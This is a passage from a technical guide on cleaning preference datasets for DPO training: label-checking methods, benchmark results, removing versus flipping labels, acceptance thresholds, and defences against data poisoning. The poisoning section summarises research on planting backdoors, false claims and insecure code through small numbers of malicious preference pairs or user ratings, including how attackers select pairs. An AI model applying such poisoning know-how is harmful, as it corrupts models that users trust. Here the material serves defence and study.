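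The judge's instructions should ask about the team's own specification. Yeh and Li asked for ratings of harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, so their judge may rate a detailed answer higher when a contributor rightly chose a short one. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that judges are sensitive to the order of the responses, favour their own writing and make up facts. When two responses differed only subtly, GPT-4's choices could split about evenly over repeated trials. Randomising the order, as Yeh and Li did, stops the judge from favouring one side across the dataset but doesn't correct its verdict on any single pair. Judging each pair twice, with the order swapped, doubles the number of judge calls but shows which verdicts depend on the order.

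The reward-gap check uses models trained on the same dataset that is being cleaned. The gap is the reward these models give the chosen response minus the reward they give the rejected one, so it is negative when they score the rejected response higher. The models learn the pattern that most labels follow, so a pair whose label breaks the pattern should get a small or negative gap. Yeh and Li trained eight models with different random seeds, averaged their gaps and treated the 10% to 40% of pairs with the lowest averages as mislabelled, reporting whichever percentage worked best on each dataset.

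This check reflects the preferences of the team's own contributors rather than an outside model's. But the models were trained on the labels they are checking, and may have memorised some of the mistakes. They also learn mistakes that many contributors share, such as choosing the longer answer, so the check misses them. Because the check always removes a fixed percentage of pairs, it will discard some even from a dataset with no errors.

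A committee of independent reward models can check the labels without being trained on them. Yeh and Li chose six public models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, that scored well on RewardBench. They tried a majority rule, which requires at least four of the six models to dispute a label, and a unanimous rule, which requires all six. If each model ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the models made their mistakes independently, the majority rule would catch 98% of reversed labels and wrongly dispute about 0.1% of correct ones. The unanimous rule would catch only 53% of reversed labels, because one mistaken model is enough to prevent a dispute. A single model would catch 90% of reversed labels but also dispute 10% of correct ones.

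Real committees will do worse than this, because reward models tend to make errors on the same pairs. Three of the six models in Yeh and Li's committee were built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Scoring HH-RLHF with all six took less than 6 hours on four H200 GPUs, compared with up to 16 hours for the reward-gap check, which has to train its models first.

The remaining checks are heuristics that don't try to work out which response is better. One has a model tag each prompt with the things it asks for, then keeps the prompts with the most tags (complexity) or those that bring in new tags (diversity). Another uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It calculates the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) of a response:

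IFD = perplexity of the response given the prompt / perplexity of the response alone

If a response has a perplexity of 12 on its own and 6 after the prompt, its IFD is 0.5. A value above 1 means the prompt made the response harder to predict, which suggests that the response doesn't address the prompt. A very low value suggests the model has little left to learn from the example. Yeh and Li tested filters based on the chosen response's IFD and on the difference in IFD between the two responses.

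### Thirteen methods on four datasets

In their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li combined these checks with removing pairs or flipping their labels to give 13 cleaning methods. They applied each method to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, the preference version of HelpSteer2, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset labelled by people and AI models together. They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen responses in each cleaned dataset and ran DPO on the pairs. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained model's answers. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for removal and the second for flipping.

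| Check | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| LLM judge | 6.113 / 5.766 | 4.189 / 3.991 | 6.928 / 5.745 | 5.657 / 5.300 |
| Reward gap | 6.333 / 5.248 | 3.889 / 4.114 | 6.482 / 6.125 | 6.534 / 5.207 |
| Committee, unanimous | 6.278 / 6.842 | 4.050 / 4.020 | 3.273 / 3.201 | 5.211 / 5.371 |
| Committee, majority | 7.287 / 7.010 | 4.253 / 4.028 | 8.478 / 3.179 | 6.834 / 5.458 |
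| IFD difference | 5.817 / 5.327 | 3.992 / 4.065 | 7.105 / 5.228 | 6.750 / 5.496 |
| IFD of chosen response | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| Prompt complexity | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Prompt diversity | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee disputed gave the highest score on all four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal raised the average score from 6.318 to 8.478, whereas flipping the labels of the same pairs cut it to 3.179. On HH-RLHF, both methods helped, with removal raising the average from 6.001 to 7.287 and flipping raising it to 7.010. Across the five checks that Yeh and Li tested with both methods, removal beat flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons.

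The majority filter also worked with other training methods. Across DPO and seven alternatives, including IPO, it beat training on uncleaned data in 30 of 32 comparisons. Results with other base models were more mixed. On four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the filter raised the score in every case on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's collectors had already discarded many doubtful pairs, so probably fewer remained for the committee to find. A team that already collects several labels per pair and filters them can expect a smaller benefit than the HH-RLHF figures suggest.

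Two of the results don't fit the idea that cleaning works by removing wrong labels. The first is on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the unanimous filter roughly halved the score and the majority filter raised it by a third. If all six models dispute a pair, a majority does too, so the majority filter removes everything that the unanimous filter does and more. Three of the runs on this dataset ended near 3.2, well below all the others. Perhaps those models shifted to a different behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, but this is a guess. The published table gives no error ranges, and repeated runs with different seeds would show whether the result is stable.

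The other odd result is that the prompt filters worked so well. The complexity filter kept the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, less than 4% of HH-RLHF, and ignored the labels, yet it beat the LLM judge and the reward gap on that dataset. Complex prompts may make better training examples. But the model also trained for only about 94 DPO steps instead of 2,500, and a shorter run may do less damage when the labels are noisy. Testing a random subset of 6,000 pairs would have helped separate these explanations, but none of the 13 methods did this.

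### Why removal usually beats flipping

If a team flips every label that the judge or reward model disputes, the final labels all match the model's, and the team has in effect discarded the contributors' choices.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the check ranks 85% of pairs correctly whether or not the label is right. Its ranking contradicts 170 of the wrong labels and 120 of the correct ones. If the team removes all 290 pairs, it keeps 710, of which 30 (4%) have wrong labels. If it flips those labels instead, it keeps all 1,000 pairs, but 150 (15%) have wrong labels. Removal leaves a smaller share of wrong labels because it keeps only the pairs where the person's label matches the model's independent ranking.

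Flipping still improves the labels in this example, because 20% of them were wrong at the start. It would make them worse if the contributors were more accurate than the check. This may explain why flipping with either committee rule helped on HH-RLHF, where the labels are noisy, while all five flipping methods hurt results on HelpSteer2. A bad flip also affects training twice in these experiments, because Yeh and Li fine-tuned on the chosen responses before DPO.

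The example assumes that every pair has a better response, which often isn't true. Yeh, Wang and colleagues had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs from HH-RLHF, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. The majority preferred the rejected response in 25% of pairs and found both responses bad in another 25%. The relabellers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46. The researchers then used the relabellers' notes to sort the unreliable pairs by cause.

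| Source of unreliability | Example | Pairs with low agreement | Pairs where both are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake | The user wants date ideas besides board games, and the chosen response only discusses board games | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective prompt with little context | Two sets of things to do in San Diego | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | A quick recommendation against a clarifying question | 29% | 25% |
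| Different thresholds | Weak advice that some people find passable and others useless | 37% | 0% |
| Both responses harmful | Both help to plan a burglary | 0% | 39% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | Neither understands the user's joke | 4% | 36% |

The table leaves out the quarter of pairs in which the majority preferred the rejected response, where most clear mistakes should be, so the 2% figure doesn't mean that clear mistakes are rare. The table does show how many other things can go wrong with a pair. Flipping can repair a clear mistake, but if both responses help with a burglary, the model still learns from a response that does so. Removal takes the pair out of training.

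Yeh and Li found something similar when they read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority rule had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products, and the models had answered with generic or invented text. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so flipping them created errors.

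Even so, comparing scores alone is an unreliable way to find pairs with two bad responses. A pair of wrong answers can pass if one is clearly better than the other, as in the earlier train example. If the responses are equally bad and the models are effectively guessing, a single judge will dispute the label about half the time, but four or more of six independent models will do so only 34% of the time.

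Yeh and Li's majority rule keeps a pair when the six models split 3–3, which is a problem for one of their explanations. They argue that a committee does better than a single judge partly because two harmful responses tend to get mixed votes, which makes the pair more likely to be removed. The committee's advantage probably comes more from disputing fewer correct labels. A team that wants mixed votes to count against a pair can require, say, five of the six votes to support the label.

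Absolute scores are a more direct sign of a poor pair. If an LLM judge gives both responses low scores, such as 3 out of 10, the team can drop the pair whichever one scored higher. Reward models are less suited to this because training on comparisons teaches them only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so a score of 2 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 2 on another.

### Models marking other models' work

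Nobody knows the true labels in these four datasets, so PrefCleanBench can't measure how many wrong labels each method caught or how many correct ones it discarded. Yeh and Li acknowledge this and evaluate each method by the model trained on the data it cleaned. But most of that evaluation relies on other models, so a high score may partly reflect agreement between models.

The reward model behind the main results wasn't on the committee, but it may favour the same kinds of response. If it does, removing the pairs that the committee disagrees with shifts the training data towards those responses, and the trained model will score better even if people notice no improvement. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models and saw much the same pattern, except on UltraFeedback, where one of the two scored the majority filter slightly below no cleaning (0.560 against 0.563).

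GPT-4o also compared answers to 200 test prompts from the models trained with and without cleaning. The win-tie rate counts a tie as a success, so two identical models would score above 50%. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is 6 to 7 percentage points either way. On HH-RLHF, the complexity filter scored 76.0% and the majority filter 70.5%, which is too close to rank them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping the labels that the majority disputed scored 55%, even though it had halved the average reward.

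GPT-4o both cleaned the data and judged the results using the same instructions, which could have favoured the LLM-judge methods. However, removing the pairs that GPT-4o disputed gave win-tie rates of only 49% on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2. In a small human check on 50 examples from HH-RLHF, people's preferences between the uncleaned and majority-filtered models largely agreed with GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old. A current judge may well make fewer mistakes, so the benchmark is weak evidence that a committee of reward models would still beat a single judge. The case for removing pairs rather than flipping their labels depends less on which models are used, because it is based on the kinds of pairs in the data. That case would weaken if a judge became clearly more accurate than the contributors, but then there would be less reason to pay contributors at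 all.

### How often open datasets fail the check

The audit of five open DPO datasets by Djuhera and colleagues avoids some of these problems because most of its benchmarks have fixed answers. The audit's reward model contradicted 20–30% of the labels in four of the datasets: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and two general-purpose collections, TuluDPO and ORPO. It contradicted fewer in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, whose makers had deliberately put bugs in the rejected responses.

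The rate at which a reward model contradicts the labels can exceed the rate of label errors, because the reward model also makes mistakes. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the reward model independently misranks 15% of pairs, the two will disagree on 22% of pairs, and most of the disputed labels will be correct. Djuhera and colleagues point out that the UltraFeedback paper reported only 59–68% agreement between people and its GPT-4 labels, so some disagreement is to be expected. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model had itself been trained on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so it should agree with some of these labels more often than an outside model would. A second reward model gave broadly similar score differences on the two datasets where they tried it.

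Djuhera and colleagues tested whether the contradicted pairs did any harm by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each dataset with and without them. Removing the pairs raised the average score on 14 benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 points in all ten comparisons. The benchmarks include mathematics problems, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions, so the gains can't come from agreement between reward models. The gains are small, but they are the clearest evidence here that pairs contradicted by a reward model's scores are worse than average for training.

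Filtering pairs by the direction of the reward difference worked better than filtering by its size. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels, keeping only the pairs whose chosen response scored higher than the rejected one raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with reward gaps above the 60th percentile lowered the average by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. The gap filter discards about 60% of the data, so part of its disadvantage may come from the smaller dataset.

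Checking the order of the responses was not enough when Djuhera and colleagues built a new dataset from all five sources. With this check as the only filter, the Llama model averaged 51.7, compared with 54.0 for the full, unfiltered TuluDPO. Adding filters for prompt quality and task mix raised the average to 56.0. Their first combined version was too strict, and the model became worse at following instructions. They fixed this partly by adding back 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs whose prompts were only of average quality. A team should therefore compare the mix of tasks before and after cleaning, since a check that treats each pair separately can remove most of the pairs on a subject without anyone noticing.

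### When to ask an expert

Yeh, Wang and colleagues argue that people should work alongside a committee of reward models, but neither PrefCleanBench nor the audit tested expert review, so the advice here is based on reasoning rather than a measured benefit. The main constraint is expert time. If a check disputes a quarter of 10,000 pairs and an expert needs three minutes for each, reviewing them all takes 125 hours. Removing them takes almost no time, so experts should spend their time on pairs that the team would not want to lose.

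Many disputed pairs aren't worth sending to an expert. Greetings and prompts with missing information don't need review, and neither do pairs with two poor responses unless someone is going to write a better one. Experts have no special authority on matters of taste. Subjective prompts, different criteria and different thresholds accounted for 94% of the low-agreement pairs in the relabelling exercise, and a clearer specification would settle more of those than a specialist could.

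Expert review is most useful when the question has an answer that the contributor or the models may not know, as with tax law or organic chemistry. It is also worth considering when a contributor with a good record disagrees with the check, or when several contributors chose the same response and most of the committee scored the other one higher. If a contributor is right 90% of the time and the check 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a disputed label has a 61% chance of being correct. Removing disputed labels automatically would therefore discard more good labels than bad ones.

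Disputes that cluster in one subject are worth reviewing even if no single pair seems important. Suppose a committee disputes 20% of all pairs but 60% of those about chemistry. Either the contributors don't know much chemistry or the reward models are inaccurate on it, and an expert could probably tell which from a sample of 50. The team should stop using the reward models to check that subject if they are at fault, or send the work to people who know the subject if the contributors are.

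The expert should see the responses in random order, without the original label or the models' scores, and should be able to rate both as good or both as bad. If the expert prefers the rejected response, the team has a reason, independent of the models' scores, to flip the label. If both are bad, the team should remove the pair.

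## Guarding against malicious contributions

Some contributors submit preference pairs to teach a model something false or harmful, such as a made-up claim about a product or a willingness to answer dangerous requests. Researchers call this poisoning. Reliability scores for contributors offer only partial protection, because a malicious contributor can earn a good score by labelling all their other pairs carefully.

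### Scattered mistakes and repeated messages

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs spread evenly over 500 subjects, and careless contributors mislabel 500 of them. The average subject then has 19 correct labels and 1 wrong one, so the correct labels usually outweigh the wrong one. Suppose someone then adds 50 pairs, all labelled to favour the same false claim about an obscure product. These pairs make up only 0.5% of the dataset, but no honest contributor has mentioned the product, so every label on that subject is wrong.

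Agreement between annotators does not protect against coordinated accounts. If a team collects five labels per pair, five such accounts will produce a unanimous vote. Reward models can also miss malicious contributions. In one test, *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) altered chosen responses to mention a particular company or political topic. A reward model gave the altered responses average scores of 57 to 61, compared with 59 to 61 for the originals and about 55 for the rejected responses. A check that compares scores with labels would probably pass most of these pairs.

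### Poisoning through DPO pairs

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives the most quoted figure for DPO. It reports that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs can be enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The dataset had 42,537 pairs from HH-RLHF, so 0.5% is about 212 pairs. Earlier work on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, needed at least 4%.

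The table shows how GPT-4 rated the harmfulness, from 1 to 5, of a poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's answers when the trigger was present. "Selected" means the attacker chose the pairs using a model already trained on the clean dataset.

| Share poisoned | Random pairs, 2 passes | Selected pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Selected pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
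| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

The 0.5% figure depends on repeated training and on choosing pairs with a model trained on the clean dataset. After two passes over the data, 212 selected pairs had hardly any more effect than 212 random ones. With random pairs, attacks on DPO needed 4–5%, about the same as attacks on PPO, so the gap between 0.5% and 4% mostly reflects how the attacker picked the pairs. DPO may still be more vulnerable, since a similar kind of selection had not helped against PPO. An ordinary contributor has no model trained on the clean dataset, and a substitute may not work well. Mistral and Gemma models shared 22% of their most influential 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

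Whether contributors can change the prompt matters even more. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped only the labels, flipping a selected 25% of pairs did as much damage as flipping a random 50%. Paid annotators who label a team's own prompts would therefore find it hard to make a model broadly harmful, and users who write their own prompts would find it easier.

Fu and colleagues ran backdoor attacks on 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. They poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF (about 4,800 pairs) or 5% of UltraFeedback (about 3,100). In the tests that promoted a company or political topic, the trigger raised the average rate of mentions by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Without the trigger, nearly all the models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

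### False claims from user ratings

A weaker attacker can only write prompts and rate the answers, as any chatbot user can. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated such a user with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. They mixed 200 malicious ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones from UltraFeedback. Most of their experiments used KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of pairs.

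After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 51% or 65% of two-option questions, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5%. Guessing would give about 51%, so in that version the model had stopped rejecting the claim but hadn't adopted it. Its score on a short general knowledge test stayed at about 60%. When the false statements were placed directly in the training data, which an ordinary user can't do, the model chose them 97% of the time.

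When asked open-ended questions, however, the model did not repeat the invented facts or fake news at dataset sizes of 1,000 to 5,000 with 10% to 40% of the data poisoned. It took 5,000 malicious examples in a dataset of 10,000 to get the false claim into 16% of answers. Insecure code was much easier to plant, appearing in 60% of open-ended coding answers at the original 10% poisoning rate. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned.

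With the same 10% share, the effect was far weaker under DPO. The false statement appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. For the two-option questions, the paper reports 11%, but does not make clear whether this is the rate or the increase over the original model. Hillel and colleagues call the DPO results comparable to those for KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51–65%. They changed only the loss, so settings that suited KTO may have suited DPO less well. The result shows that ratings alone can shift a DPO model a little, but it is weak evidence that one user could overwrite facts such a model has learned.

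### The number of bad pairs or their share

If an attack's success depends on the share of bad pairs, larger datasets are harder to poison. An attacker who needs 0.5% of the pairs to be bad would need 212 in a dataset of 42,537 but 5,000 in a dataset of a million. If success depends on the absolute number of bad pairs instead, 212 might be enough for both.

The best evidence on how many poisoned examples an attack needs comes from kinds of training other than preference optimisation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents, a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish worked at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the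 largest models' training data. The attack failed with 100 documents, so there seems to be a minimum.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the backdoor worked. The model still learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, even though the fine-tuning data included one refused harmful request for every poisoned example.

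Hillel and colleagues got a similar result for user ratings, using KTO and fake financial news. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack, 81% with 200 malicious ratings in a dataset of 2,000, and still 73% with 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 clean ones. They attribute this to the malicious examples all shifting the model in one direction, while most clean feedback concerns other things and doesn't counteract the shift.

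These results don't show whether the effect of poisoning in DPO depends on the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the dataset. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with it. But their dataset had a fixed size, so the number of poisoned pairs rose along with the share, and the same is true of the table above. A better test would hold the number of poisoned pairs constant and add clean ones. Until someone runs it, a team should set its limits as counts, because a limit of 0.1% per contributor would let one person supply 1,000 pairs in a dataset of a million.

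### How far the results carry to real systems

Larger models are not reliably safer. In the same tests with companies and political topics, the average rise in mentions for the Qwen-2.5 family was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. For the Yi-1.5 family, it fell from 2.3 points at 6 billion to 0.7 at 9 billion. These models are also small and old by current standards. Hillel and colleagues tested GPT-5 only to see whether a user could get it to produce a false statement, and didn't train it.

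Mixing in honest feedback probably helps less than its volume suggests. The ordinary data in these experiments came from public datasets that contained nothing about the invented animal. On a real platform, other users might ask about the same subject and rate the false claim poorly, which would directly counter the attack. Users are more likely to do this for a famous company than for a small one, so obscure subjects need the most protection.

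Real platforms may also have safeguards that outsiders can't see, and they may combine feedback with other training before release. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but they didn't test whether backdoors survive a realistic sequence of later training. Harmful feedback can also come from users with no malicious intent. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real chat in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. The user may have just been pleased, but the rating would train the model in the same direction as an attack.

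### Defences that researchers have tested

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three filters that had worked on image classifiers. The first flagged outliers in the model's internal representations, the second grouped pairs by their gradients, and the third removed the pairs with the highest loss. All three missed most of the poisoned pairs. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poison when the attacker had selected which pairs to corrupt, but did poorly when the pairs were chosen at random, so a less skilled attacker would have got past it.

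Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, don't try to find the bad pairs. They limit how much damage any flipped label could do. A flipped label reverses the update and has a weight of σ(u) instead of σ(−u). These two weights add up to one, so the flip changes the gradient by

β · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_c | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_r | x) ]

The method uses log-linear models, which score a response as a weighted sum of fixed features. For these models, the expression in brackets is the difference between the two responses' features, so a team can calculate the size of the change before training, without knowing which label is right. The method removes the K pairs with the largest possible change, or gives them less weight, where K is an assumed upper limit on the number of flipped labels.

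In their main test, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 labels and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the resulting model drifted from one trained on clean labels. When the attack hit the pairs with the largest possible change, removal cut the drift from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attack aimed at a particular outcome, the drift was 0.118 with removal and a penalty on movement, and 0.130 with the penalty alone.

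The second result matters more because a real attacker usually has a specific goal. The method also discards many good pairs. Across three datasets, the versions with the added penalty beat plain DPO when 20–30% of labels were bad, but at smaller shares the penalty could do more harm than good, so it is of little use against 200 bad pairs. In an ordinary language model, the expression in brackets also changes during training, so the calculation would no longer be exact.

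Changing the loss gives some protection. When Fu and colleagues attacked the helpfulness and harmlessness of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the average damage was 30.0 points with DPO and 22.7 with IPO. However, IPO also changed the model's behaviour more when the trigger was absent. Robust DPO, a variant that corrects for an assumed rate of random flips, reduced the damage only to 28.6, which is about what one would expect, since these flips weren't random.

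### Rules for the collection pipeline

Most of the rules a team collecting preference pairs would think of first are still proposals. None of these studies tested them against an attack, so the case for them is based only on inferences from what the attacks needed to work.

| Rule | What speaks for it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compare returned prompts with the originals | Flipped labels alone needed a far larger share | Proposed, with indirect support |
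| Cap each contributor | The attacks needed a hundred or more bad examples | Proposed |
| Check identity and account age | Caps fail if new accounts are free | Proposed |
| Look for near-duplicates and topic bursts | A planted claim has to be repeated | Proposed |
| Confirm factual claims independently | Coordinated contributors can agree on a falsehood | Proposed |
| Quarantine pairs before training | Patterns across accounts take time to appear | Proposed |
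| Run targeted tests after training | General scores barely change | Shown to reveal known attacks |

Comparing prompts takes the least effort of these checks. When the team supplies the prompt, software can check that it comes back unchanged. In user-written prompts, the team can look for an odd phrase that recurs across unrelated subjects.

If a team caps each contributor at 10 pairs, an attacker who needs 100 pairs must control 10 accounts. The cap should apply to the whole training set, because 10 pairs a month becomes 120 after a year. A cap this low would be too strict for paid annotators, who may label hundreds of pairs each, but a team can instead cap how many pairs each annotator labels on any one subject. An honest annotator working on randomly assigned prompts will rarely reach that limit.

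Caps work only as well as the team can tell people apart. Requiring a verified identity, or waiting until an account is, say, 30 days old, makes extra accounts harder to use. These checks also shut out some honest newcomers and require the team to hold more personal data. They don't rule out an attack, because patient attackers can prepare accounts in advance and a verified contractor can still be malicious.

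Duplicate detection should compare meaning as well as wording. Hillel and colleagues found that attacks with varied wording worked at least as well as those using a single template, so a search for identical text would miss a competent attacker. A team can convert each pair into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), group the pairs that lie close together, and count the pairs and accounts in each group. If a subject that normally attracts 4 pairs a week attracts 30, the team should hold them for someone to review rather than delete them, because the cause may be a news story. This check would probably miss a backdoor spread across many subjects.

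A reviewer should check any factual claim that appears only in the chosen response against a source the contributor didn't supply. More votes from the same pool don't count as confirmation, and an LLM judge shouldn't decide alone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that when a model fixed a mistake only because of a user's feedback, judges often preferred an uncorrected answer. A rule that rejects whatever the judge doesn't recognise would therefore discard some of the most useful corrections. For code, a security scanner can do part of the checking, which is a sensible priority because insecure code spread so easily.

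Quarantining new pairs for a few weeks gives the other checks time to work. If the team bans an account during that time, it can remove everything the account submitted without retraining the model. The delay is a drawback for teams that update often, because the responses will come from an older version of the model.

Tests after training have to cover what an attacker might have changed. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), poisoned DPO training made a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images give the attacker's chosen answers about targeted images, while the sampled answers about other images stayed correct. A team can list the subjects and claims that were unusually common in the new data and compare the model's answers on them before and after training. It should use both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, because the two formats gave such different results for false claims.

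Such tests are limited because the researchers knew what they had planted, whereas a team usually doesn't know what an attacker has planted. Backdoors are the hardest case because the team doesn't know the trigger, but it may not need the exact one. When Fu and colleagues used years as triggers, later years that weren't in the training data triggered the same behaviour. Trying prompts with varied dates, version numbers and stock phrases may therefore expose some backdoors, but a clean result can't show that there are none.

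## Setting the acceptance threshold and auditing what passes

Reliability estimates, committee votes and reward gaps rank pairs by trustworthiness, but the team still has to choose an acceptance threshold, the score below which it rejects a pair. A stricter threshold lowers the noise rate but leaves fewer pairs for training. The remaining pairs are also usually less varied, because those with difficult prompts or from contributors with unusual tastes tend to be removed first. To choose well, the team needs a way to compare a large, noisy dataset with a small, clean one. It also needs to inspect the accepted pairs, because it can only guess their noise rate until it does.

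### How many clean pairs a noisy dataset is worth

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove an error bound that gives a rough exchange rate between size and noise. It applies to robust DPO (rDPO), which corrects for random flips. For n pairs with noise rate ε and a model with d parameters, the error in the trained parameters is at most proportional to

√(d / n) / (1 − 2ε)

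For m pairs without any wrong labels, the bound is √(d / m). The two are equal when

m = n(1 − 2ε)²

so n noisy pairs are worth about n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. To see why, count a correct label as +1 and a flipped one as −1. The average label is then 1 − 2ε, which is 0.5 at a noise rate of 25%. Each label carries half as much signal, and because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, it takes four times as many to make up for this.

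Suppose a team has 10,000 pairs and a check that ranks them fairly well.

| Pairs kept | Noise rate | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 25% | 2,500 |
| Best 7,000 | 15% | 3,430 |
| Best 3,000 | 8% | 2,117 |

Dropping the worst 3,000 pairs raises the dataset's value by 37%, but dropping another 4,000 lowers it below that of the unfiltered data, even though the noise rate nearly halves again.

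The formula also shows how doubtful a pair has to be before it is worth dropping. Write S for n(1 − 2ε), so that the dataset's worth is S²/n. Removing one pair with probability q of being wrong lowers S by 1 − 2q and n by 1. In a large dataset, the worth increases only if 1 − 2q is less than half of 1 − 2ε, which means

q > 1/4 + ε/2

At a noise rate of 15%, a pair should be discarded only if its label has more than a 32.5% chance of being wrong. Of the 4,000 pairs between the two cut-offs in the table, 810 (about 20%) have wrong labels, so these pairs are worth keeping.

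### What the guide assumes

The guide compares upper bounds on the error, and the true errors may rank differently. The proof also assumes that every label has the same known chance of being flipped, but real mistakes are more common on close pairs, and filtering makes the remaining noise even less uniform. The simplest version of the result covers log-linear models. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that more data doesn't remove.

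The formula n(1 − 2ε)² doesn't include variety, but one version of the bound does. In that version, a dataset's worth is also proportional to λ, which measures how well the pairs cover the least-covered way in which responses can differ. If the filter that kept 7,000 pairs also reduced λ by 30%, their worth would fall from 3,430 to about 2,400, slightly below the 2,500 for the unfiltered data. A team can't easily calculate λ for a language model, but the example shows that a modest loss of variety can cancel out the benefit of cleaner labels.

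Cai and Li's simulations offer a way to test the guide on ordinary DPO. A simulated user with attentiveness η gave a wrong label with probability (1 − η)/2, so an average error rate of ε corresponds to an average attentiveness of 1 − 2ε.

For the population in which 80% of users were very attentive, the guide implies that all 20,000 labels are equivalent to about 13,600 clean ones, and that the labels from the attentive users alone are equivalent to about 15,400. Filtering should therefore help, and keeping only the top 80% of users raised the win rate by 4 points.

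For the population whose attentiveness averaged 0.75, keeping only the labels from the most attentive 80% of users raised the win rate by 6 points. This filtering should have done slight harm, because the labels it keeps are equivalent to only about 10,400 clean ones, while the full set is equivalent to 11,250.

One reason may be that ordinary DPO treats every label as certain, so wrong labels do more damage than the rDPO bound allows for. Another may be that the same reward model simulated the users and judged the results. A single contradiction is weak evidence, but following the guide with ordinary DPO may mean keeping too many pairs.

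### How quickly noise does damage

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how noise affects ordinary DPO. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on summarising Reddit posts and on answering as a helpful assistant. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied correct labels, and they corrupted up to half of them. They ran each setting 5 to 10 times and used the same reward model to compare T5's answers before and after DPO.

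Below a noise rate of 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved the model slightly at 45% noise, but made it worse when the labels were completely random.

The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) in the error bound follows a similar curve. It rises from 1 with clean labels to 1.25 at 10% noise, 2.5 at 30% and 5 at 40%. A filter that removes 10 percentage points of noise therefore helps much more on a very noisy dataset. Crowd-sourced pairs may be close to the steep part of the curve, since Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences were wrong.

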